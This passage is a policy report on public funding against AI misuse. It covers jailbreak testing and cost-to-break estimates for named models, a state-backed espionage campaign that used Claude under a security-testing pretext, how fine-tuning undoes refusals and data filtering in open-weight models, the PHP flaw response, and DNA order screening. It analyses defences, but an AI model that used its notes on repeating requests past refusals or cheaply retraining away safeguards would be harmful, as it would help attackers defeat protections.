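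The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the effort required has grown. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, and its experts needed 40 times as long to break the better-protected model's safeguards against biological misuse. Protection has improved only for certain models and certain kinds of request, so a strong biology filter is weak evidence that the same model is well protected against misuse for hacking.

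In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Because software can do more of the searching, the hours experts need to find a jailbreak may become a poor measure of protection. GAO warns that safeguards need continuous development and considerable resources. It cites researchers who claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release.

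Cost gives a clearer comparison between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models. Having to spend $14,000 might deter a lone amateur but not a criminal group or a state. An attacker who meets strong safeguards at one company can also switch to a competitor's model.

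This is a good reason for a public body to test every leading model in the same way. Much of what the public knows about safeguard tests comes from the companies' own accounts. AISI widened its coverage in May 2026 with a Microsoft partnership that includes safeguard testing.

Britain also funds outside research through AISI's Challenge Fund, which has £5 million for work on AI misuse, human oversight of AI and the protection of critical systems. Projects can receive up to £200,000 each (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*), so the fund could support 25 at the maximum amount. Grants of this size can pay for new methods and early prototypes. The launch announcement included no targets for working tools, and new methods will protect people only once developers build them into products.

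### How a warning travels

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped an espionage campaign that used Claude. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group, which had attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The attackers presented their requests to Claude as legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

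The recipients of such a warning need different information. Victims need to know how the intruders got in and what they took. Intelligence agencies want technical traces that might identify the group. Other AI developers need to recognise the same customer, who can open an account with them the day after Anthropic closes the old one. The public report came about two months after Anthropic noticed the activity. That is too late to help victims, but the report is still useful to security staff who were not warned privately.

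Passing information from an agency to a company is harder than the reverse, because the agency may know that an account belongs to a foreign spy but be unable to say how it knows. The nuclear classifier suggests that the agency can partly solve this by turning secret knowledge into warning signs that the company is allowed to use, without revealing the evidence behind them.

Companies can share methods more easily than customer information. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, which has a programme on nuclear risks. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes the aim as a common understanding of threats, tests and safeguards. This could help companies with weaker protection catch up without anyone sharing private conversations.

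### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, money and marriages, and the companies that run them may keep those conversations indefinitely. Rescorla warns that a company can misuse the data, thieves can steal it, or a court can order its release. A court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the New York Times. Wider monitoring for misuse would give companies a reason to keep more conversations for longer, and governments a reason to ask for them.

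The base-rate example strengthens the objection. For every real case, about a thousand innocent people would have a conversation flagged and possibly read by a stranger. Many would be students, journalists or scientists whose work involves dangerous subjects. If they expected this, some would avoid asking legitimate questions.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that companies already hold the conversations and that an automatic filter doesn't need a person to read them. This is a good defence of filters that block an answer immediately, because they can work without keeping records, but a weaker defence of account monitoring, which depends on comparing conversations over weeks. Companies can reduce the intrusion by monitoring for only a few very serious dangers, running a second automatic check before a person looks, and deleting cleared conversations quickly. Governments could also be required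 to get a warrant for a user's chats except in an emergency.

Governments can help detect misuse while respecting privacy rules. The NNSA checked the nuclear classifier with artificial prompts, so it didn't need to see real users' conversations. This gave weaker evidence about how the classifier would perform in real use. A company could strengthen this evidence by having its own staff check a random sample of real flags and publishing the share that were false.

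## What can be done when a model's weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy without filters, account bans or human review. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, but a user can remove those refusals with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, were consistently enough to undo existing methods of making models resist such retraining.

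Testers have hardly needed to retrain recent open-weight models to get help with hacking. AISI's July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking without objection.

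A stolen model raises the same problem, since the thief can also run and retrain it where the developer can't monitor it. Theft may be worse than open release, because the thief would probably choose a more capable model than any that is public, and defenders couldn't download a copy to study.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, and the delay before open models catch up gives defenders some time. AISI measures this delay by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as an open one and comparing their release dates. To compare performance, it used 70 of its narrow hacking tasks and its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on an imitation company network.

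| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It is more confident in its results on narrow tasks, because it has only a few cyber ranges. Both Chinese models had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in hacking ability. AISI says it can't predict from this result whether open models will repeat that jump. It also warns against applying the estimate to other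 abilities, which would include biology.

In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still significantly below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, by then the leading open model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch uses different tests from AISI, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened again.

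Epoch AI estimates that open models have been an average of four months behind closed models in general ability since January 2026, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months. However, the private results may exaggerate the gap because some testers run open models through hosting companies that reduce the models' quality.

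AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind the leader can handle tasks 36% to 55% as long. A gap of several months gives a public body little time to prepare. An agency that asks for money only after a dangerous closed model appears may still be waiting for its next annual budget when an open model catches up, so it needs funds and staff beforehand.

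Attackers may also save money by waiting. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous facts, so that there is no hidden knowledge for retraining to recover. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text.

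Their filter has two stages. First, a simple program searches each document for words from a list of biological terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to need further checks. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem dangerous. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. For most of the training, the researchers used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. They used both stages for only the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, and only for some models.

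The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about topics related to biological weapons. They first removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, since choosing the longest answer was correct for 46% of the original questions. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall.

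O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, in 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards that developers add after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles how a model processes harmful topics. It quickly wore off even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not weaken filtering.

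Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions based on 1,000 scientific abstracts. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract that contained the answer, and an agent with web search could find such passages. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a prompt that contained the facts. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model. This is less reassuring when a model is capable enough to combine many papers into a plan.

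The models were also small and deliberately undertrained, and the study covered only biology. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing it. Filtering also appears to be a poor way to remove general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on a few precise facts.

### How much does it cost to undo?

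Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker with suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with ten thousand steps of retraining, for less than $100 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that getting the text would be the main obstacle, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A dataset of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how good it would have to be.

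Filtering data out of a model's training set gives little protection if anyone can download that data and retrain the model. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins as a chatbot's model learns patterns in words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting features of viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the missing sequences, most of which are publicly available, and recovered almost all the lost performance. The most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79.

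Undoing the filter cost more for larger models, so the cost might be a real obstacle for much larger ones. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and they measured predictions rather than the ability to cause harm. Even so, the result is strong evidence against relying on filtering alone for biological models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

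Two other studies from 2026 used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much retraining to regain the knowledge as one that had undergone unlearning, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. Removing individual medical words and word fragments instead of whole documents raised the advantage to 13 times.

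In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make it match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This improvement was twentyfold, compared with threefold for their smallest model, and did little damage to general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, so the attack still takes little additional training.

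The gains also vary between experiments. Removing individual words was about twice as effective as removing documents in Glarou and Jaggi's test, but nearly nine times as effective according to Rathi and Radford's figures. Nobody has published such a test on an open-weight model near the frontier, where governments would most need the answer.

A developer could also confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training and delete that part before publishing the rest. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developer could also keep the complete model and offer it to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

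### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release value independence from the supplier. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and the developer can't change or withdraw the hospital's copy. The export control order of June 2026 required Anthropic to block only non-Americans from its strongest models, but screening users was so complicated that the company shut everyone out for 19 days. Security teams that relied on those models lost part of their head start over attackers. The episode increased interest in open models, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

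Some safety research requires access to the weights, including AISI's work on how models function internally. Open models are also cheap. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report from November, which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, because the service is designed to make switching between models easy, but its figures also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines.

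Opponents of releasing weights stress that a release is permanent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that sufficiently capable open models could help people use public information to develop biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Filtering training data offers little protection against this, as the tests that put facts in the prompt showed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Both men have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who want to run models. OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, but the New York Times reported that it was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective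 bans over blanket restrictions*.

Much of the disagreement is about what a new release adds. An American ban would do little against attackers if equally capable Chinese models were already available, and it would deprive law-abiding companies of a useful tool. But a model that is more capable than anything already public creates a new danger that nobody can reverse. It therefore makes sense to compare each model with those already available before its weights are released.

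### What governments have done

The US testing programme does not include this check. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that the White House told AI companies in August that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested under the June executive order. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt too. The programme is voluntary, so Chinese developers might not have taken part anyway, but an American developer can now publish a model without this review. CAISI can still test models on its own initiative. It examined Kimi K3 with AISI before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, though neither body had the power to stop the release.

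In July, the White House considered banning particular Chinese models, but in November an official described its policy on open-weight models as "strong support". That same month, the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips to make it harder for China to train its best models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam argues that such controls work only at the right chokepoints. Restricting chips may delay new models but has no effect on copies of models already released.

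The congressional report that Uren describes recommends building up American open-weight models, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants safer ones to be a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the companies would regularly publish capable models that had passed independent risk tests. Attackers can retrain an American model as easily as a Chinese one, so more American releases would reduce misuse only if they came with such tests or with protections that resist retraining.

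Britain has supported research on those protections. AISI staff co-wrote both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study, and the protein researchers used Isambard-AI, a supercomputer funded by the British government. Filtering is affordable, since O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. A government could pay for a shared filter and offer it to every developer, but developers would have to use it before training, and it would not change the models people have already downloaded.

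## What does public money buy to find and fix software flaws before attackers do?

An attacker with an unrestricted open-weight model still needs a software flaw to exploit. Repairing the flaw works against every attacker, whichever model they use, so governments have begun to pay for AI tools that find and repair flaws.

### Finding, fixing and installing

To protect users from a flaw, someone has to find it, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, called a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it) and reach one machine without the patch.

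AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Kertai and Castro's *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* describes how Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) reports that the number of flaws discovered worldwide in 2026 was on track to roughly double the 2025 record.

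Models can also draft patches, but someone must check that a patch removes the flaw without breaking other programs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from controlled or pilot settings. It also cites experts who warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of the code it writes.

Installing patches is the slowest step because it depends on millions of separate owners. It is also urgent, because once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack machines that still run the old version. AI makes that comparison faster.

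Finding flaws faster lengthens the backlog unless repair speeds up too. Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws a month and receives 12 reports, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the reports to 24 and the team still fixes 10, the backlog grows by 14 a month, seven times as fast. Each report in the backlog describes an exploitable flaw that several people already know about, and any of them could leak it.

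### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. When it runs out of memory, it stops its current task and jumps to its clean-up code, which may then work on a half-built piece of data. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that an attacker who puts the right content in a web request can exploit this to run programs on the server.

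The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, had known about the weakness since at least 2024. Its security team considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks and nobody could see a practical way to exploit the weakness, so the work stalled. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) quotes the foundation's admission that the delay was "a structural failure", which the foundation blamed on the team's decisions and lack of resources.

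In August 2026, researchers at Calif, a security company, turned the weakness into a working attack. They used an AI model, but a person chose where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later used AI to find the flaws independently. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug had gone unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

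The foundation planned to release the patch at the same time as the big software distributors, but details leaked two days early and it had to rush the patch out on 21 October. Someone outside the group may already have had the method by then. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, logged attempts on 17 October.

Five days after the patch, the security company Censys could sort the PHP services it saw on the internet roughly as follows, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*.

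| State of the service on 26 October | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs a fixed version | 11 million |
| Vulnerable, and the owner can install a finished official update | 8.8 million |
| Runs version 8.1 or older, with no finished official update | About 24 million |
| Hides its version | About 58 million |

For three of the older versions, the foundation published only corrected source code, which someone still had to build into an installable package. Some Linux distributors and support companies did this, often without changing the version number, so the third group includes some services that are in fact safe.

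Patching also slowed quickly. Owners updated about 4.3 million services a day on 22 and 23 October, but only about 346,000 in the 24 hours before the count in the table. At that rate, patching the 32.4 million services still listed as vulnerable would take 94 days. In early November, about 29 million of the 46 million servers with known versions still appeared unpatched, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026).

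The damage so far has been much smaller than these numbers suggest. Three weeks after the patch, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts told ITPro that the threat had been overblown. The worst reported campaign broke into 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and stole passwords and secret keys. A successful attack depends on the exact version of PHP and on how the server handles memory, so a universal exploit is hard to write. But SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security company Trail of Bits says it has an exploit that works on ordinary configurations, which is a reason to stay cautious even though the company hasn't released it.

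The precautions also caused disruption. Britain took 32 government services offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

Finding these flaws probably raised the risk for a time, because attackers learned a technique that most of them had apparently lacked while tens of millions of machines were still vulnerable to it. But leaving the flaws alone would also have been risky. Three groups found them within a few months, so a criminal or spy with a similar model could have found them too and told nobody. The case for paying to find flaws is therefore strong only if someone also pays to repair them.

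Few people work on PHP's security. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. In July, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced that a "very small team" was struggling to keep up with security reports, and that it had taken on another developer to help for a few hours a week.

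PHP had received public money before, when Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds widely used open-source software, paid for a security audit in 2024. Over about two months, auditors found 27 problems, 17 of them related to security, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* (2025). The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says the developers addressed every issue the audit identified. PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025) explains that the auditors had to concentrate on the most critical components because a full review would have taken years. The audit clearly improved PHP, but the known memory problem remained, and a one-time audit does not provide the yearly income that maintainers need.

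### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, was the largest public experiment in automating both the finding and fixing of software flaws. Seven teams reached the final. Each had built a "cyber reasoning system" that had to work without human help on real open-source programs where the organisers had planted flaws.

The systems combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, in which software runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A language model can read the code, suggest where a flaw is likely and propose inputs that would reach it. A crash proves that the flaw is real. The system then writes a patch, rebuilds the program, and checks that the same input no longer crashes it and that it still passes its ordinary tests.

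DARPA reported that the finalists together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and fixed 43 (61%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and fixed 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

That is much less than an expert's time would cost, but it covers only running the systems. DARPA paid $29.5 million in prizes over the whole competition, including $4 million to first-placed Team Atlanta, $3 million to Trail of Bits and $1.5 million to Theori. The 77% is a combined score for seven systems, so someone who used only one should expect to find fewer flaws.

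The competition also left out the part of repair that defeated the PHP team, which was choosing between several fixes that might each break other people's extensions. A planted flaw usually has a small fix that a test can confirm. When there are several options, a model can list the consequences of each, but somebody with authority over the project has to decide which consequences its users will accept.

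All seven teams released their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, offered another $1.4 million to help bring the technology into critical infrastructure. Using the code elsewhere took more work because the teams had built it for the competition's cloud computing setup. Trail of Bits made a smaller version of its system that runs on a laptop, and members of Team Atlanta later built a framework, OSS-CRS, to run the teams' systems outside the competition setup.

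Commercial models have since become much better at finding flaws. OpenAI credits its work on PHP to its own models and partners, and Calif used frontier tools through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. The released systems can still help maintainers because they provide free code for testing suspected flaws and checking patches, whichever model suggested them.

### The American clearinghouse

If several companies use AI to scan the same software, its maintainers may receive reports of the same flaw from each, as happened with PHP. The executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which need patches first.

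The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's 30-day deadline. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes an official saying that engineers from industry and government would sort and fix the flaws together. The White House declined to name the companies involved. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the White House hadn't said which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. It also reports that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything.

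At least part of Gold Eagle is operating. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software that collects flaw reports, checks them and removes duplicates. It sends the reports that qualify to VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Maintainers, who are often part-timers, get one good report instead of the three they might have had.

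The clearinghouse's effect on repairs is harder to judge. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already coordinating checks and helping to deploy patches (Mondaq, *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. In the PHP case, OpenAI says it led the coalition of researchers and security companies that worked on the flaws for two months.

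Gold Eagle also creates a risk, because a central collection of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Companies may hesitate to share flaws for that reason, and also because the NSA, which helps run the clearinghouse, uses unpatched flaws to break into foreign computers. A published rule that every flaw sent to Gold Eagle goes promptly to the software's maintainers would make the clearinghouse easier to trust.

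### What CISA must do

The same order gave CISA 30 days to issue instructions for protecting civilian federal systems and to establish or expand services that support AI-enabled defence. It also told the agency to make security tools easier for state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators to obtain. The Federal Register text lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. Where appropriate, the tools may include covered frontier models, meaning those that score above the classified hacking benchmark.

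CISA acted on the first duty in June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws first. CISA's reason was that AI is shortening the time between a patch's release and the first attacks, ExecutiveGov reports. Such orders can set short deadlines. CISA listed the PHP flaws as under attack on 26 October and gave federal agencies until 29 October to deal with them.

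A hospital or water company has no such deadline, because CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies. The order promises help to everyone else but provides no new money for it. It directs the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes with spare funds for developers of AI tools that detect flaws, and it makes all its instructions subject to available appropriations.

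### Britain's two planned centres

The British package of 24 October 2026 includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre. AFP says the government's plans include investment in AI tools that identify weaknesses across critical infrastructure. Both projects are new commitments, announced four days before the budget, so there are no results to assess yet.

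The part of Britain's response to PHP that worked was the existing National Cyber Security Centre, which advised organisations to take their systems offline if they couldn't patch them. This protected the systems effectively, but people lost the services.

If a centre could tell each organisation which of its machines were exposed, organisations could shut down machines more selectively. The PHP case showed that scanning from outside would not be enough. More than half of PHP services hide their version, and many that report an old one have already been fixed. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that teams relying on external scans got misleading answers "in both directions". The new centre would also need organisations to keep accurate lists of their own software and share them, which may be harder to obtain than the AI tools.

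### Subsidised tools, or people to install the fixes?

Kertai and Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, propose that Congress create a one-time $500 million matching credit for using frontier models to find and repair flaws in critical or widely used systems. They argue that prevention is worth the price because cyberattacks cost the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and that state and local governments often lack the resources to defend themselves. CSIS also wants Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and asks for technical expertise as well as tools.

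Prices support part of this argument. A city water company can't negotiate early access to a restricted model as a large bank can, and it has little money for experiments. But a matching credit requires recipients to spend their own money too. If the government matched spending dollar for dollar, large companies could claim the credit easily, and the poorest hospitals might get nothing.

The sum is also small when split among many organisations. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, and an equal split would give each about $8,900. That would pay for about three weeks of a security engineer who costs $150,000 a year, or about 105 full-length runs on a cyber range at the $85 per run that AISI calculated for an earlier Claude model.

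Those three weeks may be worth more than the 105 runs. The PHP patch was free, and governments around the world told people to install it, yet most of the servers with known versions still appeared vulnerable two weeks later. A subsidised model would only have alerted their owners to a flaw that was already in the news. A hospital also buys most of its software from other companies and often can't change the code, so when a tool finds more flaws, the hospital often has to wait for suppliers to fix them.

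The objection is weaker where AI can do the work that staff have no time for. Many owners stay on old versions of PHP because their websites' code won't run on new ones. Software can do much of the work of converting that code, and a capable model could probably test the result too. A credit that paid for conversion and testing would address one cause of the delay. The BRIDGE AI Act, a House bill, would have CISA try out a scheme to ease its own shortage of specialists by bringing in experts from universities, national laboratories and companies. The bill would do little for a small utility that has nobody to call for help.

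Public money can also go to people whose work reaches many organisations at once. Ondřej Surý, a Debian Linux developer, released repaired packages for PHP versions 5.6 to 8.1 on Debian and Ubuntu, and commercial suppliers covered versions as old as 5.5 for customers who pay for extended support. A government could fund such repairs and have them released free to everyone. It could also fund a shared filter that blocks attacks before they reach a server. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, switched on protection against the PHP attack about nine hours before the public announcement, including for users who pay nothing. A filter can miss a new variant of the attack, so it doesn't replace the patch, but it protects a small hospital until its one technician installs the patch.

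## What does public money buy to stop or spot a biological attack?

Instructions for a biological weapon, unlike a program that exploits a software flaw, can't be used as soon as they are written. Someone still has to obtain the genetic material, turn it into a working organism or toxin, grow enough of it and release it, and each step takes materials, equipment and skill. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, only about one in 17 finished all three core tasks, although the researchers supplied the materials.

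AI is making some of these steps easier. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study published in August 2026 in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Earlier that year, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the materials cost of a test protein by about 40%, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

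Governments can step in when someone orders DNA, and again when the first people fall ill.

### How a supplier checks an order

A biologist who needs a gene usually orders it online by sending a supplier its sequence. Before making the DNA, careful suppliers use software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, so good software also translates the DNA into the protein's building blocks and compares those. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a smallpox virus protein. Its sequence is public, so anyone could copy it into an order form, but the software should recognise it.

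A match doesn't prove that an order is dangerous, because harmful microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. A specialist therefore looks at what the sequence does and who ordered it. A university vaccine group may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, while a new customer with a home address and no employer probably doesn't. The supplier then ships the order, delays it while asking questions, or refuses it.

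Suppliers began screening DNA orders voluntarily. In 2009, leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. But screening costs money and annoys some legitimate customers, and a supplier that skips it can charge less. The safety benefit goes mostly to people who never buy DNA, so suppliers have only a weak commercial incentive to screen.

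It is also hard to say how much coverage is enough. Sentinel Bio, one of the funders of the novice trial, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Suppose 80% of suppliers screened orders and each caught 90% of the dangerous ones. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would get a dangerous order through 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who needed three such orders from three suppliers would succeed about 2% of the time. But a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed every time. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures that leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

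### The American rules

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set baseline standards for the synthetic DNA and RNA industry in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The following April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy attached conditions to federal life sciences funding in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers with this funding were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The same applied to benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

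In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening nucleic acid synthesis, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) supported the call for legislation because only Congress could clearly extend the rules to laboratories without federal funding.

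For the next year and a half, suppliers had little idea what would be expected of them. The 2024 framework had set 13 October 2026 as the date for a harder kind of screening, in which suppliers would also look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't come from a listed organism. ChinaTalk says the framework had already been scrapped by then. But Ram (2026) still expected the change to take effect, and pointed out on 2 October in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

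The replacement came on 5 November, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, compares the new policy with the earlier rules. These are the main differences.
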